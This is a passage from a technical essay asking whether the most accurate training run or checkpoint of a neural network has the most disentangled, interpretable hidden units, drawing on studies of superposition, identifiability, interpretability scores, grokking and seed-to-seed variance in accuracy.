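A second theorem extended the result to networks that receive mixed data rather than the factors themselves. Its published proof had an error, and the corrected version requires the activations to be a linear function of the factors. For nonlinear codes, the evidence for separation comes from experiments. The correction includes a counterexample to the unrestricted theorem, a nonlinear code that mixes the factors and still predicts the data exactly. Its read-out weights have the same overall size as those of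 the best linear code, and it uses half the energy.

Whether a network separates its factors also depends on the training data. In the example, the rotated unit needs the larger offset only because *a* and *b* are sometimes at their lowest together. If that never happened, the offset could be smaller, and so would the penalty for mixing. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact conditions under which factors get their own units in linear autoencoders, networks that reconstruct their own input. This happens when the combinations in the data are spread widely enough, whether or not the factors are statistically independent. Two networks could thus reach the same accuracy on different sets of drawings, but training would favor separating the factors only in the network whose set includes the extreme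 combinations.

### Memorised examples and general features

Neither argument so far gives much reason to think that networks that perform better on *new* data have cleaner features. The best mechanistic reason to think so comes from a toy study by Anthropic, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, in which Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained very small networks on datasets of different sizes and looked at what each one stored.

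The inputs had 10,000 features, which were simply the entries of a long list of numbers. Each feature was zero 99.9% of the time. The network had to compress the list into two hidden units and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Two hidden units can't represent 10,000 features, so the network had to leave most of them out. With a small training set, the training examples formed a regular pattern. For instance, five examples would sit at the corners of a regular pentagon in the plane of the two hidden units, while the directions for the features looked randomly scattered. With a large training set, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the others. The small-data networks had memorised their examples, while the large-data networks had learned features that also occur in new inputs.

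Between these extremes, neither the examples nor the features had a clean layout, and the error on new data peaked before falling again. This is a form of *double descent*, in which more data makes a model worse for a while. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the three stages, although the changes came at different dataset sizes. He also varied how often features occurred, and the networks switched to representing features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. Changing the strength of the weight penalty didn't affect when they switched.

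If real networks behave like this, features will be easier to find in a network that generalises well than in one that generalises badly. Henighan and colleagues call their theory naive and leave open whether it applies to real models.

Even in the toy model, the clean features aren't in separate units. The model has five feature directions and only two units, so each unit must respond to several features, an arrangement researchers call *superposition*. The pentagon's orientation is also arbitrary. The reconstruction depends on W only through WᵀW, and for any rotation Q, (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW. Rotating the pentagon therefore changes the activations of both units but leaves every reconstruction the same.

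A network can also lay out its features well and still memorise an example. Jermyn trained one network on 30,000 examples and repeated a single example five times. The network represented that example alongside four of the five features, in place of the fifth. The study compares networks trained on different amounts of data, so it gives a reason to expect a difference between a network that memorises and one that generalises. It provides little evidence about two seeds that both generalise and whose validation accuracy differs by two drawings in a thousand.

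### What the data alone can't settle

The case against the claim begins with networks that learn without labels. Locatello and colleagues proved, as mentioned earlier, that anyone can scramble a set of independent continuous factors without changing their overall distribution. The proof is a recipe for doing it:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, so that every factor is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
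2. Replace each percentile by the matching value of a standard bell curve. The points now form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle.
3. Rotate the cloud, using a rotation that mixes every coordinate with every other.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

The rotation leaves the distribution of the cloud unchanged, so the new factors have the same distribution as the old ones and are just as independent. But each new factor depends on all the old ones. For example, suppose the old factors are the horizontal and vertical position of a shape on the page, both measured as percentiles, and the rotation in step 3 is 45 degrees. A shape at (0.5, 0.5) keeps its coordinates, but a shape at (0.9, 0.5) gets (0.82, 0.82), so moving the shape horizontally changes both new coordinates.

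The ordinary and scrambled positions can describe exactly the same set of drawings, and a representation that perfectly separates the two positions in one pair completely mixes those in the other. A better score on held-out drawings won't show which pair is real.

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of separating factors without labels, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. They argue that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state those assumptions. The energy penalty is one example, but the theorem shows how much it depends on the restriction to linear codes. A scrambled code has the same distribution of activations as the original, so it has the same energy and the same lowest activation. If nonlinear scrambling is allowed, energy and non-negativity alone therefore give no reason to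 favor the original code over the scrambled one.

Labels change the situation, but only for the factors they describe. The shape network's nine answers show that colour and shape matter, and they rule out many scrambled alternatives, but they contain no information about position. The answers constrain the network's outputs, but many different hidden layers may produce the same outputs.

### One function, many hidden layers

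Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom a hidden layer has in a simple case. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, whose units pass on a weighted sum without any further function. If W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it, the output is W₂W₁x. For any matrix Q with an inverse,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

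So Q can change the hidden activations without changing the outputs. Q can be a rotation, like the 45-degree one, or something much more drastic. For instance, the two units could hold a + 10b and b, and the next layer would then compute 2a + b as 2 times the first unit minus 19 times the second.

Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly even though the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The activations have a clear structure, but it has nothing to do with the hierarchy.

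Testing on new data or adding noise to the inputs doesn't remove this freedom, because the error in both cases depends only on the product W₂W₁, which Q doesn't change. A network can therefore have low error on new examples and be robust to noisy inputs even if its hidden representation has an arbitrary shape.

Noise in the *weights*, by contrast, affects the two networks differently. If the weight of 2 in the example is off by 0.1, the plain network's output is off by 0.1a, while the output of the network with a + 10b is off by 0.1a + b, which is about ten times as much. Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions most robust to weight noise minimise the total squared size of the hidden activations and the outgoing weights. In these solutions, the task and the training data fix how similar the hidden activations of any two inputs are, so items that are close in the hierarchy have similar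 activations and the elephants no longer appear. The same is true of solutions that minimise the total squared size of all the weights.

Even these solutions are fixed only up to a rotation or reflection. A rotation doesn't change the size of the weights or activations, or the effect of weight noise. So in a linear network, small weights can give the layer a meaningful overall arrangement but can't assign factors to individual units.

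Braun and colleagues map the possible solutions but deliberately leave out the training process, which may only ever reach the orderly ones. They mention evidence that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights step by step, tends towards solutions with special properties such as small weights. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) analysed pairs of linear networks that gradient descent had trained from small starting weights, on separate noisy datasets from the same source. With twice as many training examples as inputs, their formula gives a correlation of 0.5 between what the two networks learn when signal and noise are equally strong. The correlation rises to 0.83 when the signal has five times the variance of the noise, although the error on new data is the same in both cases.

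Umar and Laio also trained a linear network and a ReLU network on the same data, generated by a linear rule plus noise. The linear network had lower error on new data at almost every dataset size. But closeness between inputs in the ReLU network's hidden layer predicted closeness in the linear network's hidden layer better than the reverse. By this measure, the less accurate network had the more informative representation. The measure treats the layer as a whole, so it doesn't show which network had cleaner units, and the two networks differ in design as well as accuracy.

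A more direct test of premise 2 is to check whether representations with separated factors do better at a task that plainly requires those factors. In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues used a visual puzzle from IQ tests, in which the solver picks the missing picture in a grid from six candidates. The rules of the puzzle involve factors such as colour and size. The researchers trained 720 networks to represent the pictures. Half were autoencoders with penalties that encourage separate factors. The other half used BYOL, which has no such penalty and trains a network to represent altered copies of an image similarly. They then trained ten reasoning networks on each representation, 7,200 in all.

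On pictures of simple 3D objects, BYOL representations that mixed the factors were at least as useful for reasoning as the more disentangled representations from autoencoders. With two kinds of reasoning network, the best BYOL representations led to 87.1% and 88.0% correct answers, and the best autoencoders led to 84.8% and 87.0%. The BYOL representations scored 0.13 and 0.12 on a disentanglement measure that allows comparison between layers of different sizes, while the autoencoders scored 0.60 and 0.68.

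The accuracy of a linear probe at recovering the factors did predict success. Among the BYOL networks, with one kind of reasoning network, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with puzzle accuracy, while the disentanglement score had a correlation of −0.46. Among the autoencoders, some disentanglement scores correlated with puzzle accuracy, but most of that correlation disappeared when the researchers compared representations with similar probe accuracy. More disentangled representations kept a small advantage early in the training of the reasoning networks. These results support premise 1, since the factors had to be available, and count against premise 2, since they didn't have to be in separate units.

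### When accuracy does constrain the hidden units

Most networks people study are nonlinear, and a nonlinearity removes much of the freedom that Braun and colleagues found. A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary in the input space and a positive value on the other. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of its units, so it can bend only where some unit switches on or off. If the output has to bend where *a* = 0, some unit must switch there. A unit that computes ReLU(*a* + *b*) switches where *a* + *b* = 0, so it can't take that unit's place.

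Braun and colleagues list the changes to a ReLU network's hidden layer that keep the output exactly the same. You can reorder the units, or multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. You can also add units that the next layer ignores, or split one unit into two copies that divide its outgoing weight between them. A general rotation would change the output. Earlier work found that these are the only changes possible when one network learns to copy another exactly, although other settings may allow more. If several units are active for every input in the data, some of the freedom to mix units linearly returns, because a ReLU that never switches off is a linear unit with an offset.

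A fixed set of units can still mix the factors. If the right output is the absolute value of a + b, a network can compute it as ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b). The output bends along the line a + b = 0, so a good fit requires a unit that switches along that line, and such a unit mixes the factors a and b.

Requiring a certain accuracy also constrains a network much less than requiring an exact function. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave exactly the same output for every training image, even though the adjustment had replaced the original pattern of similarities between inputs with one unrelated to the task.

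High accuracy is therefore weak evidence about single units unless several other conditions hold. The questions must depend on the factors in a way that makes the network keep all of them available at once, and the network must get the probabilities right as well as the answers. It must also have few spare units and non-negative activations, with a penalty on both activity and weights. The data must include widely spread combinations of the factors. The result is also more likely to hold in late layers, where activations can be close to linear in the factors.

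Even if the shape network met all these conditions, it might not have a unit for red. Whittington and colleagues extend their argument to categories and predict that each category a network has to report will get its own group of units. The shape network reports nine categories, so they would predict a unit or group for "red square", another for "red circle", and so on. Training the network to report colour and shape as two separate answers would be a better way to get units for red and for square.

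## Do hidden units become clearer as accuracy rises?

According to premise 3, the more accurate of two networks has gone further in giving each factor its own hidden units. Researchers have measured how accuracy relates to clarity, both across trained networks and during single training runs. Nearly all of them used photographs or text without a full list of factors, so they measured how easy units are to describe or how closely units match labelled concepts. Both measures are only indirect evidence that a unit isolates a factor.

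### Hundreds of finished networks

In the largest comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues computed their Machine Interpretability Score for more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. The models differed in design and training data, but all were trained, at least in the final stage, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The average score per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate models tended to score lower. The correlation between accuracy and average score was −0.54 in the paper's chart and −0.5 in its text, so accuracy accounts for somewhat more than a quarter of the variation between models.

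The models' scores differed mostly because of their worst units. The clearest units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, but some models also had a large group of units scoring just above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A low-scoring model still has plenty of clear units, but it has more units that nobody could make sense of.

GoogLeNet had the highest average. Also called InceptionV1, it was Chris Olah's example of a network that was both stronger and more interpretable than its predecessor. Many models that have since overtaken it in accuracy score lower, which is evidence against the idea that better models are easier for people to read. It is weaker evidence about whether their units are well separated, because the score is based on human judgements of similarity, and the crisp, alien concepts that Olah expected in very strong models would do badly on it.

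The models also differ in many ways besides accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues found that units in wider layers tended to score higher, and that convolutional and linear layers scored higher than layers that only rescale activations. If newer designs have more of the low-scoring layers, they could be more accurate and less clear without one causing the other. An earlier study with human participants, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, covered nine models with accuracies from about 60% to 85%. It found no relation between accuracy and clarity when people saw real photographs as examples, but clarity fell as accuracy rose when they saw computer-generated images.

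Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found nearly the opposite. Larger, more accurate convolutional networks tended to have clearer units than smaller, less accurate ones. ResNet50v2, a more extensively trained and more accurate version of the image classifier ResNet50, also had clearer units than the original. To measure a unit's "clarity", they collected the images that activated it most strongly, cropped them to the relevant part, and used a separate vision model to calculate how similar the crops were in meaning, averaged over all pairs. In user studies, their measures had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements.

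Dreyer and colleagues scored only the penultimate layer, where units are close to the network's output, while Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over all layers except the first and last. Near the output, a better classifier may have units that each respond to a single class, and images of a single class look alike. For example, ResNet50 had a unit for mop-like texture that it used to recognise both mops and Komondors, which are dogs with white, mop-like coats, whereas ResNet50v2 had a unit specific to Komondors. The Komondor unit's images have more in common, but the texture unit is arguably closer to representing a single factor.

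The measures also differ in which units score highly. Suppose a unit responds to anything blue. Its top images might show a fish, a car and the sky, which have little in common in meaning, so its clarity would probably be low. But someone who had seen those images next to ones that barely activate the unit could easily predict that it would respond to a blue door. The Machine Interpretability Score imitates this prediction task, so it probably favours simple visual features more than clarity does.

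The choice of models could also affect the result. Dreyer and colleagues compared a small number of popular networks, and the less accurate convolutional ones were often narrower. They suggest that a narrow network such as ResNet18 may have too few units for its concepts, so some units have to represent several. Their vision transformers were less clear than their ResNets, even though transformers can be very accurate. Clarity could therefore rise with accuracy within one family of designs but fall across many families. Rankings of families are also uncertain, since Colin and colleagues' correction for guessable answers reversed the order of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

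The disagreement extends beyond vision. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved a model's performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity. The review describes whether to encourage monosemantic units as an open question.

Data with known factors provides some support for premise 3. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) compared many networks that learned to reconstruct images. Among networks given limited information about the factors during training, those with lower reconstruction error had higher DCI disentanglement scores and larger mutual information gaps. Networks trained without this information were less disentangled. But reconstruction error isn't validation accuracy, and a classifier can discard factors that a network must keep to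 reproduce the whole image.

### Small changes to one design

Premise 3 is about networks of a single design, so comparisons that change one thing at a time are more relevant. Bau and colleagues started with an AlexNet that recognised places with 50.0% validation accuracy, and trained a variant with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread during training. The variant reached 50.5% but had far fewer units that matched a labelled concept. They suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, with much the same effect as when they rotated AlexNet by hand.

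In another experiment, they tripled the number of units in the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 and simplified the layers after it. This network was half a percentage point less accurate than the standard one but had detectors for many more concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, didn't add many more.

Some of their other results favour premise 3. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, lowered accuracy to 49.2% and left the network with fewer object detectors but more texture detectors. Among the designs, ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, which is roughly their order of accuracy. Networks with more object detectors also tended to be more useful for a new task, recognising human actions in photographs. Part of that correlation arises because networks trained with labels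 did better on both counts than those trained without them. The most useful network for that task, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, had fewer object detectors than the same design trained on places.

Changes to training can therefore move accuracy and clarity in the same direction or in opposite directions, and some change clarity a lot. Dreyer and colleagues trained four networks to recognise 26 kinds of animals and objects, with and without a penalty on the activations in the penultimate layer. The penalty raised average clarity by 9 to 15 percentage points, for example from 45.0% to 60.2% in a ResNet34. This fits the theoretical argument that penalising activity favours specialised units.

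The relation can also differ between tasks. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) compared units within a single network. They extended Bau and colleagues' method so that a unit's label could be a logical formula, such as "(water or river) and not blue". For each unit, they measured how closely the best formula matched the unit's activity, and how often the network was right on inputs that activated the unit.

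In a network that recognised scenes, accuracy was somewhat higher when well-explained units were active (a correlation of 0.31). In a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was lower when such units were active (a correlation of −0.60). Many of the easily explained units in the second network had learned crude shortcuts, which a short formula can describe well because they are too simple for the task. One unit, for instance, made the answer "contradiction" more likely when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second didn't.

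If the sentence network had learned to rely less on these shortcuts, it might have become both more accurate and harder to explain. Mu and Andreas didn't test this, because they measured both correlations in finished networks. They conclude that the relation depends on which concepts the researcher searches for.

### One network from start to finish

Following one network through training avoids most of the problems of comparing designs. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and computed the average score after each one. Before training, the score was already above chance, and example images suggest that many of the random units depended heavily on colour. The units were clearest by this measure after the first epoch, when the score jumped to about 0.93 and accuracy was still near its lowest. The score then declined over the rest of the run as accuracy rose.

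Zimmermann and colleagues think the scores may drop because of the order in which the network learns features. At first, simple detectors for colours and shapes give quick gains, because a feature such as a lot of blue makes a fish more likely. The network later replaces these detectors with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise. The images that activated the units with the largest drops in score fit this idea, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis. If it is right, this network moved away from the single-factor units that premise 2 predicts, such as a detector for blue.

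Other researchers saw the opposite trend with different measures. Bau and colleagues saved snapshots of their AlexNet as it trained. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear at about 10,000 steps, roughly one pass through the training images, and more appeared later. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) followed a ResNet-18 as it learned to recognise places over 40 epochs. After the first epoch, most units in its last block of layers responded to lines, patterns and textures. Later, more units matched a concept, and more of those concepts were objects and scenes. Two units they tracked matched their final concepts by about epoch 10. When they set the learning rate so high that the network reached only 3% accuracy, the units never covered a wide range of concepts.

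The scoring may explain much of this conflict. The labels used by Bau and colleagues include 584 objects and 468 scenes but only 11 colours, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts it detects. A layer with only colour detectors could therefore score at most 11, however clean the detectors were. Replacing some of them with detectors for beds and trees would raise this score but could lower the Machine Interpretability Score. Whether the network is becoming "clearer" depends on whether the researcher wants simple features or a wide range of concepts.

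Dreyer and colleagues expected longer training to make units clearer, as it seemed to have done for ResNet50v2. To check, they trained four networks on their 26 categories for up to 400 epochs. Clarity mostly stayed level or fell:

| Network | Clarity at epoch 39 | Epoch 199 | Epoch 399 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.7% | 43.8% | 43.3% |
| ResNet50 | 51.2% | 46.6% | – |
| VGG-13 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 42.7% |
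| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 36.4% | 34.0% | 33.8% |

They acknowledge that this contradicts their comparison of finished models and suggest that networks may overfit more on the small dataset than on the full ImageNet. The changes are also small compared with the effect of the activity penalty.

Class selectivity, which measures how strongly a unit favours one answer, follows another pattern. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked it in ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. It rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next three to five epochs in the early and middle layers before levelling off, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

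To find out whether the early rise in selectivity served a purpose, they added a penalty that discouraged selective units. Applying it from the start made the final network significantly less accurate, but applying it from the fifth epoch onward made little difference. They conclude that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a finished network remain from the start of training. A selective unit in the peak checkpoint is therefore an unreliable sign of how the network reached its accuracy, because the unit may have mattered much more at epoch 2.

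*TopK Language Models* (2025) reports that the most specialised units in its language models came to respond to a narrower range of words during training. In these models, certain layers keep only their largest activations and set the rest to zero. One unit at first responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers, but later did so in nearly all of them. Because this design forces most units to be inactive at any moment, an ordinary language model might not behave the same way.

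None of these studies reports that clarity peaks when validation accuracy does. Where clarity rises with accuracy, much of the change happens early. If accuracy peaks at epoch 60, that checkpoint has to be cleaner than epochs 50 and 70, as well as epoch 1, to count as the cleanest. No published study appears to have compared the peak checkpoint with others from the same run on data with known factors. A researcher could easily do this with something like the shape network by saving every checkpoint and computing its DCI and mutual information scores for colour, shape and position.

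### When a network starts to overfit

One internal measurement does seem to follow performance on new data closely. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set the activations of a network's units to zero, one unit after another in random order, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. The area under the resulting curve is large if the network can lose many units before it fails, and small if it relies heavily on each one.

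They first compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly shuffled labels. A network can only fit shuffled labels by memorising them, and the memorising networks failed much sooner as units were removed. Next they trained 200 networks of one design on unaltered CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the starting weights, data order and learning rate. The five that generalised best were more robust to losing units than the five that generalised worst.

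They then followed a small network as it learned to recognise handwritten digits. The area began to shrink when the training and test losses started to diverge, so the network began to rely more on single units just as it began to overfit. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the area and the test loss during training was −0.73.

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether the area could replace a held-out set for choosing a model. They trained 192 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings, and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between area and test accuracy. When they repeatedly drew 48 of the combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area, it was the most accurate of the 48 only 13% of the time, but among the top five 83% of the time. On average, its accuracy was about one percentage point below the best. The area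 is therefore good enough for avoiding bad settings, but much too coarse to separate neighbouring checkpoints, or seeds whose accuracies differ by a fraction of a point.

This is evidence that generalisation is detectable inside a network. But robustness to losing units is different from having a unit for each factor, as the plain and rotated networks from earlier show. Both compute 2a + b, where *a* and *b* have mean zero and the same variance σ². The plain network has outgoing weights of 2 and 1, so silencing each unit in turn causes average squared errors of 4σ² and σ². The rotated network has weights of 2.12 and 0.71, which give errors of 4.5σ² and 0.5σ². The mean over the two units is 2.5σ² in both networks, even though the plain network's units separate the factors perfectly and the rotated network's units mix them completely.

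Morcos and colleagues found that memorising networks were also more sensitive to random noise added to all the units at once, so their fragility wasn't specific to single units. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to losing units but made the units less selective for single classes, much as it had reduced the number of concept detectors in Bau and colleagues' AlexNet. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was only 0.10 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.43, meaning that more selective units tended to matter less.

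### Grokking

The best case for the claim comes from *grokking*, in which validation accuracy stays low long after a network has memorised its training data, then suddenly rises. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example in the baseline run for its method of speeding up grokking. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which is 5 more than 97.

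The network answered over 99% of its training problems correctly before step 1,000. Its validation accuracy stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps after that, then reached 99% at about step 79,000.

There are only 97 × 96 possible problems, so Sheppard and colleagues could map each unit completely, using a grid with a cell for every pair of numbers, shaded by the unit's activation. By the end of the run, the maps they show had highly regular patterns. Blurred and partial versions of these patterns were visible earlier, while validation accuracy was still near zero, so the sudden jump in accuracy came at the end of a gradual change inside the network.

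Nanda and colleagues had earlier worked out what such a change consists of, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their network learned to add two numbers *a* and *b* modulo 113, and they found that it did so with waves. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents *a* and *b* by their sines and cosines at a few such frequencies and combines them using the identity

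cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and the matching one for the sine. For each possible answer c, it then computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113 and the wave has completed a whole number of turns. Adding up several frequencies makes the right answer stand out from the rest.

Once they knew which frequencies the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues could test earlier checkpoints for them. One measure, the *restricted loss*, is the network's loss when only those frequencies contribute to its answers. Another, the *excluded loss*, is its loss on the training data when they are removed. The run had three phases:

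1. **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The training loss and the excluded loss both fell, so the network was fitting the data without the waves.
2. **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to depend on the waves. Its ordinary training and test losses hardly changed.
3. **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The network lost the memorised solution, and its performance on new problems improved sharply.

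Weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero, probably drives the second and third phases, because the wave method solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other operations, explains why the improvement looks sudden. The network already has the general method before the jump, but noise from the memorised solution hides its answers. Accuracy rises sharply once the general method is strong enough to compete with that noise.

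In this setting, high validation accuracy identifies a network with a simpler and more regular mechanism, and it can be a better guide than training time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the theory that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete under weight decay. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising if training continues on too little data. A developer who kept the most accurate checkpoint of such a run would avoid the later, memorising ones.

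However, validation accuracy is a poor measure of what the network learns before the jump. Two checkpoints from early and late in the plateau can both score near zero, although the early one has mostly memorised its data and the late one has nearly finished learning the general method. Early stopping with any patience shorter than the plateau would produce a network that had only memorised its training problems.

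The evidence for gradual progress is also partly circular. As the review points out, researchers usually derive measures of progress from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. They therefore measure how closely a checkpoint's mechanism resembles the final one. A checkpoint with a different but equally orderly mechanism would score badly.

A network can have a regular mechanism without having a separate unit for each factor. The factors here are the two input numbers, and the network has to combine them at some point because the answer depends on their sum. The wave method mixes the factors, yet people can describe it exactly. Grokking supports the idea that networks which generalise have more orderly internals, but it is much weaker evidence that their hidden units are disentangled.

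### Ties at the top

Even when accuracy and clarity rise together during a run, several checkpoints may tie for the highest accuracy. With 1,000 validation drawings, accuracy can take only 1,001 values, so two checkpoints of a good network will often have the same score. Once a network reaches 100%, every later checkpoint that also scores 100% ties with the first.

The choice between tied checkpoints then depends on the software. A program that replaces its saved checkpoint only when accuracy improves will keep the first, and one that also replaces it after a tie will keep the last. In a grokking run, the two could differ in how much of the memorised solution is left. *ExPLAIND* (2025) describes a transformer that learned addition modulo 113 and fitted nearly all its training data by about step 800. The researchers stopped training when test accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939, so the network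 they studied lacks any cleanup that would have happened later.

Hidden layers can keep changing after a score has stopped improving. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 epochs, long after the classifiers had fitted their training data almost perfectly. They compared the same layer at different epochs by measuring how similarly it arranged a set of images. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the first layer of their convolutional networks ended up more like its random starting state than like the layer at the best early-stopping epochs. The measure ignores rotations, so it can't show whether individual units became cleaner or more mixed.

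Validation loss can break many of these ties. But enlarging a network's final weights can lower the loss without changing the hidden units, because it makes the network more confident in answers that were already right.

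## Does picking the most accurate training run pick the clearest one?

The argument for studying the network with the best validation accuracy depends on two assumptions: that this network really is the most accurate (Premise 4), and that more accurate networks have clearer internal representations across seeds. Either can be false, and the first is false more often than you would expect given that labs usually keep the best run.

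### Lucky seeds

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images. Some passed 95%, so they made over 10% fewer errors than average.

To find out whether the lucky seeds had produced better networks, Jordan split the test images into two halves, using one to choose a seed and the other as new data. The network with the highest accuracy on the first half was not above average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by 0.02 percentage points. Runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other only when training was short, such as 4 epochs.

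The reason is that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors. Almost all of them get the easy images right, and they differ on the borderline ones. For example, 36.2% of the runs got one particular image right and 60.7% got another right. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. So a run's accuracy behaves like the number of heads in a long series of tosses of biased coins. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, the coin tosses alone give measured accuracy a variance of

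(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For the 10,000 test images, this comes to a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 0.149. Variances of independent contributions add, so the small excess in variance estimates how much the runs differ in accuracy on new images of the same kind. Jordan estimated that this accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.033 points across runs, and found almost the same value, 0.034, for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

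*Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* had drawn the opposite conclusion. It reports a gap of nearly two percentage points between the best and worst of 10,000 seeds, and treats the stable spread of scores as evidence that some seeds are intrinsically better. But coin tosses also produce a stable spread, so we need something like Jordan's split to distinguish better seeds from lucky ones.

Jordan also derived a shortcut for yes-or-no tasks. Under a condition that trained networks roughly meet, the variance due to luck is about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of validation examples. For a yes-or-no version of the shape network with 2% errors on 1,000 validation drawings, the standard deviation is √(0.02/2,000), or 0.32 percentage points, which is about three drawings. A lead of two drawings is therefore no reason to prefer one seed to another.

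Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, call the upward bias in a top score the winner's curse. In a practical example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each of its probes from 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. The chosen seed's test loss was lower than the median seed's by an average of 0.008 across designs, and by a median of only 0.003. Another seed often did much better on the test data than the chosen one.

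### When runs really do differ

Jordan's result applies to stable training that runs to convergence, with test data that resemble the training data. Outside those conditions, choosing the seed with the best validation accuracy can find a more accurate network. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one language task. For the smaller model, the top 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Training the larger model was so unstable that test accuracy varied by more than 15 points. The estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller model. Dodge and colleagues got their large gains from rerunning the larger model, so those gains were probably real.

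Other recent work also finds real differences between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the seed when fine-tuning a language model moved its score about twice as much as the sampling error of the 1,000-question benchmark. If the runs had differed only by independent chance on each question, their scores would have spread no more than the sampling error, so some runs must have been better than others. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that retraining an image generator with a new seed moved its quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same generator.

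Premise 4 is therefore reasonable when some runs fail outright, but weak when every run succeeds, as when a lab is choosing among ten good seeds.

A run can also have a lasting advantage in something other than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes won't alter the network's answer. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the shares on two test sets had a correlation of at least 0.966. For networks trained on the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation was as low as 0.311. Clarity might be a stable property of a run, as this share was for the digit networks, even when the run's lead in accuracy is luck.

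### Jagged peaks within a run

The accuracy curve of a single run has the same problem. Suppose the shape network's true accuracy is flat at 98% from epoch 50 to epoch 80. Its measured accuracy will still move up and down, because small changes to the weights change how it classifies a few borderline drawings. The peak checkpoint is the one that happened to get the most borderline drawings right. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their errors, so these fluctuations can be smaller than the differences between seeds, but choosing the best of many checkpoints can still favour a lucky one.

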